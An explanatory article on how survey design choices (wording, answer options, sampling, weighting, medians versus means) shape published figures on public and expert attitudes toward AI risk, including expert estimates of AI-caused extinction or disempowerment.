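# Measuring attitudes toward AI risk: how survey definitions shape the results

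## How a survey turns an attitude into a number

Surveys of attitudes toward AI risk measure how people judge the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, from lost jobs and false news to human extinction. Polling organisations and universities survey the general public, and research groups survey people who study or build AI. The results mostly circulate as single figures, such as the share of adults who worry, the probability of catastrophe, or the rise since last year.

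*Introducing the Total Survey Error framework* (Pennay, 2014) shows the choices behind each survey figure as two lines that meet in the final result. The first line runs from the population researchers want to describe, through the list from which they draw a sample, to the people who answer. The second runs from what researchers want to measure, through the question they write, to the answer they record. Error can enter at every step of either line.

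### From an attitude to a category

Nobody can observe an attitude directly. Psychologists call such a variable a construct, and the textbook chapter *Understanding Psychological Measurement* lists attitudes as examples, along with fear and extraversion. To measure a construct, researchers need an operational definition, which specifies exactly how they will do so. In a poll, that definition consists of a question, its answer options and a cut-off.

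Pessimism about AI is a construct, which a survey might measure by asking, "Will AI's impact on the country be positive or negative?" To turn the answers into a percentage of pessimists, researchers need a rule, such as counting everyone who picks "somewhat negative" or "very negative" as a pessimist. One construct can have many operational definitions. Researchers have measured stress, for example, both with questionnaires about recent life events and with levels of the hormone cortisol. Close agreement between such measures is good evidence that they capture the same thing.

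A person's answers to different questions about AI often do not agree. Ruth, an invented respondent, uses AI every day and finds it a great help. She expects many people to lose their jobs because of it, and she puts the probability that it will cause human extinction at 2%. The table shows her answers to four questions. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked American adults about personal benefit. The questions about jobs and the country come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The extinction question and all the cut-offs are illustrative.

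| Question | Ruth's answer | Cut-off | Ruth counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| How beneficial will AI be for you personally? | Very beneficial | "Mostly" or "very" beneficial makes an optimist | An optimist |
| What impact will AI have on employment and jobs over the next 10 years? | Somewhat negative | Either negative answer makes a pessimist | A pessimist |
| What impact will AI have on the US over the next 10 years? | Equally positive and negative | Only a positive or a negative answer counts | Neither |
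| How probable is it that AI will cause human extinction? | 2% | 10% or more makes a pessimist | Not a pessimist |

Ruth holds the same views in every row. If the researchers lower the last cut-off from 10% to 1%, she counts as a pessimist in that row too, even though her answer hasn't changed. She is not unusual. Among the 483 frequent AI users in the Annenberg survey, 57% expected a negative effect on jobs, but only 29% expected a negative effect on the country.

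Another rule determines how the shares of people in each category are summarized as the attitude of a whole population. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* described Americans as "broadly pessimistic" when 42% expected negative effects and 17% expected positive ones. That description is correct if pessimists only need to outnumber optimists, but not if they need to be a majority.

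### Five kinds of question

Surveys of AI risk ask about five things. These can sound alike in a headline, but the same person can seem worried when answering about one and unworried when answering about another.

- Feelings, such as whether AI leaves a person more concerned or more excited. Someone can feel uneasy about an event that she thinks improbable, as nervous flyers do.
- The balance of benefit and harm. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from 2026, has a seven-point scale that runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A person who expects great gains and great losses may end up in the middle of it, beside a person who expects little of either.
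- The probability of an event, such as human extinction. Ruth's 2% leaves 98% for futures that she may think splendid or dismal, so the figure does not fix her overall view.
- Priority among problems. A person can think AI dangerous and still rank rent or health care above it, because a ranking depends on the competition as well as on AI.
- Support for a policy. A person may want rules for a technology that she likes, or reject them for one that she fears because she distrusts the government.

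Survey data show such combinations in real people. Eom and colleagues asked about harm and benefit in separate statements. In their survey, 69.5% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents agreed with both statements, which a single balance question would have hidden. People's views on regulation can also differ from what their view of the balance would suggest. In the spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought that the government had done too little to regulate it.

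### Who answers

A thousand people can represent a country only if they resemble the rest of its population. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. American pollsters often draw home addresses at random from the postal service's list and invite the residents by mail to join an online survey panel. The chance of being selected is known, but nobody knows how likely a selected person is to join, as Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* points out. In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up, usually online and for a reward.

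That study, by a nonpartisan American polling organisation, compared three opt-in samples with three probability panels, each of about 5,000 people. The researchers checked the answers against 28 figures from high-quality government data on subjects such as voting and health. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. The panels did worse on one item, turnout in the 2020 election, which they overstated by 8 or 9 points. People who join panels seem to be more civic-minded than other people.

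Much of the opt-in error appears to come from people who click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included four trap questions in an opt-in survey of 11,114 people. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of the trap questions.

Bogus respondents in opt-in polls tend to say yes to everything, which distorts estimates of rare views the most. An opt-in poll in 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question word for word on its own probability panel, the share was 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). An opt-in finding that a small minority holds some startling belief about AI may be inflated in the same way. But opt-in and probability samples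 can give similar results for the broad opinion of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*

Readers cannot tell from the label "representative" which type of sample a survey used. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they did not use the word consistently.

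### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample but 35% of the population. Each graduate then counts as 0.7 of a person (35 ÷ 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 ÷ 50). Weighting corrects the result only to the extent that the graduates who answered think like the graduates who did not. It also makes the result less precise, because some respondents count more than others. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

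The margin of error is the range, usually at 95% confidence, that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If 1,000 respondents split evenly, p × (1 − p) is 0.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If researchers ran the same poll 100 times, they could expect about 95 of the results to fall within 3.1 points of the figure they would get by interviewing everybody.

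Pollsters multiply the margin of error by the square root of the design effect to allow for weighting. The summer Annenberg survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which widens its margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5.

The margin is largest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually quote that maximum margin for the whole poll, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. Increasing the sample from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 narrows the margin by only about a point. Subgroups have much wider margins, such as 6.9 points for 200 people. The group of AI enthusiasts had just 84 people, so the margin on the 43% of them who wanted more regulation is about 14 points. Comparing two polls requires a separate, wider margin.

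AAPOR adds that the margin of error does not apply to opt-in polls, but publishers still report one. For example, CBS News (2026) gave a margin of ±2.7 points for an AI poll of 2,064 adults by YouGov, whose panel members sign themselves up. Such a figure depends on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences between volunteers and everyone else, which is hard to check.

### Median and mean

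The formula above applies to a share of people. A probability of extinction is a different kind of percentage, because each respondent supplies the number. "5%" in a headline could mean that one person in 20 expects extinction, or that the middle respondent gives it a one in 20 chance.

Researchers have to summarize these numbers as well. Suppose that nine people, including Ruth, answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 2%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 10%. If the most worried person says 90% instead of 50%, the mean rises to nearly 15% but the median stays at 2%. A newspaper could also report that 44% of the group (four of the nine) see at least a 5% chance of extinction.

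All of these are correct summaries of the same answers. The median describes a typical respondent and is little affected by one careless or extreme reply, but it would be the same if the four most worried people were twice as worried. The mean takes into account how worried they are, so one person's answer can shift it.

Averaging the answers on a worded scale treats the steps between them as equal, but the step from "somewhat negative" to "very negative" may not be as large as the step before it. Reporting the share of people who chose each answer avoids this problem.

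### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. It doesn't cover coverage error, which arises when the sampling list or survey method misses part of the population, as an online survey misses people without internet access. Nor does it cover non-response bias, which arises when people who respond hold different views from people who don't. If people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, the survey will overestimate worry, however large the sample. Response rates matter especially in surveys of experts, most of whom may ignore the invitation.

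Other errors come from the questionnaire. Pollsters can measure some of them by giving two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* collects examples from its own polls:

- Wording. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did.
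- Answer options. After the 2008 election, 58% picked the economy from a list as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words.
- Question order. In December 2008, 78% were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The share was 88% when a question about President Bush's performance came just before.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a bias of their own, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

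These gaps run from 10 to 25 points, yet the stated margin of error for a poll of 1,000 people would still be about 3 points. Election polls give some idea of how far the total error exceeds the stated margin, because they can be checked against the vote count. *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (Kennedy, 2024) cites a review of American polls from 2020 in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin, compared with the 5% or so expected from chance alone. One group of researchers has proposed doubling the margin. Polls on attitudes to AI can't be checked against a vote count, so the size of their error is unknown.

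Another error, which survey methodologists call specification error, is the gap between the construct researchers want to measure and what their question captures. Surveying more people does not close this gap. In surveys about AI, it can start with the word "AI" itself. Eom and colleagues gave their respondents a description that mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations. Ruth may be thinking of the chatbot she uses at work, and her neighbour of a future machine cleverer than any human. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter secondraven, repeated an earlier poll with 500 American adults, added interviews about what they had in mind, and found that they were judging different things under the name "AI".

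## Concern, pessimism and the balance of benefit and harm

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

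Three different headlines fit these answers:

- A bare majority of Americans are more concerned than excited. The margin of error is 1.8 points, so the share among all adults probably lies between 50% and 54%.
- Concern leads excitement by 43 points (52 − 9).
- Nearly nine in ten Americans, 89%, are at least as concerned as they are excited (52 + 37).

Readers might conclude from the first headline that the country is evenly divided, and from the third that it is almost unanimous. An AI company could also correctly report that 46% of Americans are at least as excited as they are concerned (9 + 37). Both this figure and the 89% include the 37% of respondents who are equally excited and concerned.

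### Who picks the middle option

People like Ruth, who have strong reasons for both feelings, choose the middle answer, and so do people who feel little of either. Some people with no opinion probably choose it too, since Pew does not offer "not sure" on this question. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults on Pew's panel about AI's impact on society, and offered both a middle answer and "not sure". Of these adults, 31% expected the impact to be equally positive and negative, and another 13% were not sure.

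The 52% is also a mixed group, because the question compares concern with excitement without measuring the strength of either. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited counts as "more concerned", and so does someone who is extremely worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about each feeling separately and found that 80% of respondents were concerned (38% very, 42% somewhat) and 35% were very or somewhat excited. At least 15% were therefore both concerned and excited (80 + 35 − 100). Quinnipiac's 80% includes all of these people, but Pew's 52% leaves out anyone who is equally concerned and excited.

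A newspaper could therefore correctly report that 38%, 52%, 80% or 89% of Americans are concerned about AI, depending on which question it uses and which answers it counts as concern.

### Making people take a side

Questions about benefit and harm measure judgement instead of feeling, but the middle option matters just as much. In May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 American citizens whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society; 51% were pessimistic and 25% optimistic. Pew and Annenberg asked whether AI's impact would be positive or negative, and only about 40% in each survey answered on the negative side.

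The results in the table differ because Pew and Annenberg offered a middle answer, while The Economist/YouGov and Quinnipiac did not. The last column counts only the people who took a side.

| Source | Subject | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure or no opinion | Negative, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Society, next 20 years | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% | 71% |
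| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | The US, next 10 years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 8% | 68% |
| The Economist/YouGov | Society, long term | 25% | Not an option | 51% | 24% | 67% |
| Quinnipiac University | People's day-to-day lives | 34% | Not an option | 55% | 11% | 62% |

In each of the first three polls, about seven in ten of the people who took a side were negative. The Economist/YouGov poll seems to have a pessimistic majority more because it lacked a middle option than because its respondents were gloomier. The last column is useful for comparing polls, but it leaves out people in the middle, who might split quite differently from everyone else if they had to choose.

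Quinnipiac's question also offered no option for people who expect AI to make little difference to them. In the same poll, 47% said AI currently affects their day-to-day lives only a little or not at all, yet only 11% gave no opinion on whether it would do them more harm or more good. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January whether AI had helped or harmed them, 53% said it had not made much difference, 26% said it had helped and 20% said it had harmed them. Fox asked about the past and Quinnipiac about the future, so both results can be right. But without a neutral option, some of Quinnipiac's 55% may have expressed an opinion they hold only weakly.

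### Three meanings of "pessimist"

YouGov (2026) summarised the May poll as showing that twice as many Americans were pessimistic as optimistic. Respondents had chosen the word themselves. Annenberg applied it to people who expected negative effects, whether or not they would have called themselves pessimists. In April, Fox News (2026) used "AI pessimism" to mean an unfavourable opinion of AI, which 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats held.

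People can have an unfavourable opinion of AI without being pessimistic about its future. A person can dislike what AI is doing to schools today and still expect it to cure diseases in 20 years. Asking people to describe their own outlook has a different weakness, because each respondent decides what there is to be pessimistic about. Jobs are clearly part of it. YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried that AI would replace jobs their families depend on called themselves pessimistic. But so did 35% of those who were not worried about such jobs at all, and they must have had something else in mind.

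The choice of question can change which age group seems most worried. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Yet younger adults worried more about losing jobs they rely on.

Poll results also differ for young people. In YouGov's results, people under 30 were the most optimistic age group, at 33%. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 11% of people under 30 expected a positive impact on the country, the lowest share of any age group. Gottfried and colleagues also found them the most negative about society. The samples differ as well as the questions, because YouGov (2026) draws its respondents from an opt-in panel.

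### Nervous about a product they approve of

Two polls in 2025 seemed to conflict on American opinion about AI. On Pew's concern question, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos (2025) asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In the United States, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed.

Ipsos's American sample does not appear to have been more enthusiastic about AI, even though the survey covered only online adults under 75. In that sample, 64% agreed that AI products and services made them nervous, and only 38% that they made them excited. Worry had a large lead when Ipsos asked about feelings, but respondents were evenly split when it asked whether the benefits of these products outweighed their drawbacks. Since 42% agreed that they did, at least 6% of respondents were nervous about the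 products and still thought them beneficial on balance (64 + 42 − 100).

The two polls also asked about different things. One asked about products and services, many of which people choose for themselves. The other asked about "increased use in daily life", which also covers AI that an employer, a school or a call centre has chosen for them, and they may resent that more.

The question format could also have affected the results. Ipsos used agree-or-disagree statements, and people's tendency to agree with them would raise the shares who saw more benefits, felt nervous and felt excited. If the statement had said that AI has more drawbacks than benefits, more people might have agreed than disagreed.

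### What people have in mind

Another explanation is that respondents had different effects of AI in mind. On 30 October 2025, secondraven, a newsletter that belongs to a commercial research firm, put the statement from this Ipsos poll to 500 respondents. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought only about AI's effects on themselves, such as saving time at work. In this group, 62% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. Among them, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

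The firm presents this as the reason why Ipsos and Pew got different results. There are several problems with that.

The secondraven poll did not reproduce the overall result of the Ipsos poll it was repeating. It found 50% in agreement and 20% in disagreement, while Ipsos had found a tie. In the secondraven poll, 30% gave neither answer, compared with 17% in the Ipsos poll. This suggests that secondraven's answer scale had a more prominent middle or "don't know" option, though the article does not list the options. Such an option could explain why fewer people disagreed, but hardly why more people agreed.

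Second, the 36% who considered society were only about 180 people. With that few, the margin of error on the gap between two answers is about 12 points, so the group's 8-point lead for drawbacks could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, since benefits led by 52 points in the other group and trailed by 8 in this one.

Third, what people picture may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. If everyone in the study had answered like those who considered society, drawbacks would have led by 8 points, whereas concern led by 40 points in Pew's survey. There is still a difference between feeling concerned about AI and judging that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

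The interviewer asked people for their reasons after they had answered. Thinking about society may have made them more negative, but people who already disliked AI may also have mentioned job losses and surveillance because these are good reasons to give.

Asking everyone about both subjects avoids that last problem. Gottfried and colleagues did this and found that 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative impact on themselves and 23% a positive one. The negative side led by 24 points on society and by 8 on people's own lives, a difference in the same direction as secondraven found but much smaller. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 37% were positive and 35% negative about AI's impact on their own lives, but 17% were positive and 41% negative about its impact on the economy. These results are harder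 to compare because only the economy question had a middle option. YouGov adds that Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many topics, so the pattern is not unique to AI.

It does not always hold, either. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and still found 55% expecting more harm than good.

People also differ in the technology they picture. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked people to describe in their own words the first technology that came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films like "The Terminator", 7% mentioned images and videos, and 3% mentioned search engines. Another 4% gave a negative opinion of AI. Quinnipiac tries to narrow this range by first describing AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks such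 as creating text and images and making decisions, but that description still covers uses as different as writing a poem and choosing a military target.

Answers also depend heavily on which area of life a question covers. Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 asked about 13 areas. For medical research and discoveries, the share expecting a positive impact was 41 points larger than the share expecting a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, the negative share was larger by 63 points. A general question about AI leaves each respondent to weigh such areas against one another. Fairly small changes in topic also affect the results. Annenberg's respondents were hopeful about medical research, but when Quinnipiac asked about health care, 45% expected more harm than good and 43% expected more good than harm.

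### Moving too fast

Questions about the pace of AI seem to give a simpler result. In each of five polls from 2026, a majority of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. The most recent, by AP-NORC (a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC), sampled 2,140 adults from a probability panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the exact shares for that poll, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) gives them for the January Fox News poll.

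| Source | Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClearPolling | Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not an option | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
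| Ortutay and Sanders | AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The two Economist/YouGov polls show how much a "don't know" option can change results. They were taken three weeks apart, and only the second offered that option. The share who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 71% to 65%, but among people who gave an opinion it rose slightly, from 71% to 74%. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, which makes the margin on the change about 5 points, so a reporter could have mistaken the 6-point drop for a real fall in concern.

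These polls also suggest how unsure people answer when they have to choose. Without the "don't know" option, "too fast" was 6 points higher, "about right" 5 points higher and "too slow" 1 point higher, so the unsure seem to have split about evenly between "too fast" and the other answers. If Pew's unsure respondents had done the same, half of the 16% would have joined the 63%, for a total of 71%. Excluding them instead gives 75%, which assumes that they would choose "too fast" as often as everyone else. The 71% estimate is rough because YouGov also changed the wording of the question between the two polls.

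Fox News and AP-NORC found lower shares among people with an opinion, and more people who thought AI was moving too slowly. Both asked about AI in the United States, which may have reminded people of competition with China. Other differences could also explain the result. Fox News surveyed registered voters, three quarters of them by telephone, and AP-NORC ran its poll months after the others. Fox News also asked about the "use" of AI, and someone may want schools to slow down with chatbots without wanting researchers to slow down, or the other way round.

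The polls differ more on the gap between the political parties than on the views of the public as a whole. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, the gap was 5 points.

Rounding can make the polls seem further apart. Fox News described its 59% as "6 in 10". Pew Research Center's chart *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows 63%, which is closer to six in ten than to two-thirds. The results differ by 4 points, but the rounded descriptions differ by nearly 7.

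None of these questions specifies what AI is moving too fast for. Respondents may mean too fast for the law, for workers who need new skills, or for their own comfort. In separate Fox News questions, 59% said that AI was moving too quickly and 63% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. RealClearPolling combined these results when it wrote that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly. The share who held both views could be anywhere from 22% to 59%, and nobody asked respondents whether they saw a connection between the two.

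Quinnipiac's question about pace used a clear but different standard, respondents' own expectations. In that poll, 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, an answer that someone enthusiastic about AI could happily give.

### What each question can support

The finding on pace is the most robust of these results because it holds across different wordings, samples and answer options. The other results depend more on how the pollster asked. For each type of question, the table gives a headline that the answers support and a similar one that overstates them.

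| Question | Justified | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited (Pew) | Far more Americans lean towards concern than towards excitement | Half of Americans are afraid of AI |
| More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | In 2025, Americans were split on the merits of AI products | Americans are relaxed about AI |
| Optimistic or pessimistic (The Economist/YouGov) | Twice as many Americans call themselves pessimistic as optimistic | Half of Americans expect a catastrophe |
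| More harm or more good (Quinnipiac) | When pressed to choose, most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life | AI has harmed most Americans |
| Pace (all five polls) | Most Americans think AI is moving too fast | Most Americans want AI development to stop |

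## The probability of catastrophe: which event, by when, and on what condition

Ruth, the invented respondent, puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 2%. The question had no deadline, so her answer covers all future years. If a pollster asked about extinction before 2050, she might say 0.5%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that machines will ever do every job better than people, and she cannot imagine weaker AI killing everybody. If the pollster told her to assume that such machines will exist, she would therefore say 5%:

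P(extinction) = P(such machines exist) × P(extinction if they exist) = 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

If the event also included a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their lives, she might say 8%.

A probability of catastrophe has a definite meaning only if the question specifies the event, the deadline and any condition, and many published figures leave out at least one of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of "doom", which range from less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for his fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the word can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Different definitions can hardly explain a gap that wide, but they could explain much of the difference between the estimates of people in the middle of the list, such as Geoffrey Hinton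 at 10–20% and Paul Christiano at 46%.

### Four questions in one survey

The best-known expert figure, 5%, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. That October, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 and said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so that people worried about risk would have no special reason to take part. Of those they reached, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

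Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the impact question, they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

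Each person randomly received one of three versions of the other question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause, and the control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added a 100-year deadline to the general wording.

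| Question (2023) | Event | Deadline | Condition | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | "Extremely bad" outcome | None | High-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| General | Extinction or disempowerment | None | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | Extinction or disempowerment, through loss of control | None | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | None | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

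A newspaper could report any figure in this table from 5% to 19.4% as the experts' view. A minority of very high answers raised the means, but the other answers also varied widely. On the general version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The mean was 1.8 points lower with a 100-year limit than without one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most respondents may have noticed the limit but expected any catastrophe to happen within a century anyway, since their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047.

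### A narrower cause with a higher probability

The result for the control version is harder to explain, because its median probability was twice as high as the median for AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Someone could also deliberately use AI to design a weapon, for instance. The probability of extinction from loss of control alone should therefore be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general.

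The inconsistency is between the two groups, not within any one person's answers, because each respondent saw only one version. The software assigned respondents to the groups at random, so the groups should have held much the same views.

Could it be chance? An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread around the mean. Dividing each by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the mean:

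- General version: 23 ÷ √1,321 = 0.63 points
- Control version: 26 ÷ √661 = 1.01 points
- Difference between them: √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points

The difference between the two wordings is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The means differ by 3.2 points (19.4 − 16.2), or 2.7 times the standard error. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys. The 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Only about 150 people answered each version that year, so the 2022 gap could be chance on its own, but it is in the same direction.

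The median probably doubled because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few seem to pick anything between 5% and 10%. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, so the middle respondent was among those who said 5%. On the control version, 51% did, just enough to move the median to 10%. The margin of error on the difference between those two shares is about 5 points, so chance alone could have caused the change in the median. The means, which differ by about a fifth, give a better idea of the size of the effect.

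One possible explanation for that fifth is that a vivid cause makes disaster seem more likely. The phrase "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think up their own route to disaster, while "inability to control" gives them one they may know from films or from colleagues' warnings. Psychologists have long known that people can judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

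Some respondents may also have read "human inability to control" in the control version as a given, and estimated the chance of catastrophe *if* humans cannot control advanced AI. That conditional probability would be higher. AI Impacts tests questions on people who think aloud as they answer, which makes such misreadings less likely but does not rule them out.

The survey cannot separate these two explanations. Another version of the question, about deliberate misuse, would help. If it also drew higher answers than the general version, that would suggest that naming any cause is enough to raise answers.

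AI Impacts' *FAQ* reasons that a narrower cause or an earlier deadline can only lower a probability, so if all three versions of the question have medians of at least 5%, researchers as a whole must put the overall risk at 5% or more. By the same logic, the control version's median implies an overall risk of 10% or more, but the people who estimated the overall risk gave a median of 5%. The general version is enough to support the 5% figure, and the control version adds less support than the argument suggests.

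The impact question and the other three also produced mismatched answers, this time from the same people. They assigned 9% on average to an "extremely bad" outcome, but about 16.6% to extinction or disempowerment, with the three versions combined. One might expect the impact question to draw the higher figure, since it gives extinction as its example and assumes very powerful machines.

Some respondents may have classed disempowerment as only "on balance bad". Others may have feared a catastrophe from weaker AI, before high-level machine intelligence exists. Respondents also had to divide 100% between the "extremely bad" outcome and four others, but their answer to the extinction question didn't have to fit a total. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or disempowerment, because the answers to the two questions were close.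 The medians were close, but the means were much less so.

### What disempowerment adds to extinction

AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. The survey does not describe such a future, so one respondent may imagine machines that keep humans alive but make every important decision, while another imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. Some people fear an AI takeover but do not expect it to kill everyone, and their answers would fall sharply if the question covered only extinction.

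Nobody knows how the 5% divides between the two. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations and says "it isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction". It sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, since several respondents mentioned other risks in written comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about outcomes other than extinction. This evidence is thin, and AI Impacts itself calls some of it anecdotal. AI Impacts also warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, which is true whatever the share is.

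Many reports use that summary anyway. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the survey for a "mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". Both versions leave out disempowerment. They also differ by a factor of nearly three, because the first figure is the median and the second is the mean.

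The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about extinction on its own, defining it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated catastrophic risks and debated them. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters.

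The difference between ESPAI's 5% and the 3% median among the tournament's AI experts is not a reliable estimate of the probability of disempowerment. The two studies had different respondents, and the tournament had so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval around their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. To find out how much disempowerment adds, researchers would have to ask the same people about each outcome separately.

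### Severity, date and the pace of progress

The ESPAI answers show what researchers thought in the autumn of 2023, more than three years ago. AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon" in October 2025 but had not published them by early December 2026. People are betting on those results in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market whose creator extended its deadline in March 2026 to wait for them.

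More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round, from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and another was about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

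| Event | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | None | – | 62% | – |
| More than 10% of people die | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
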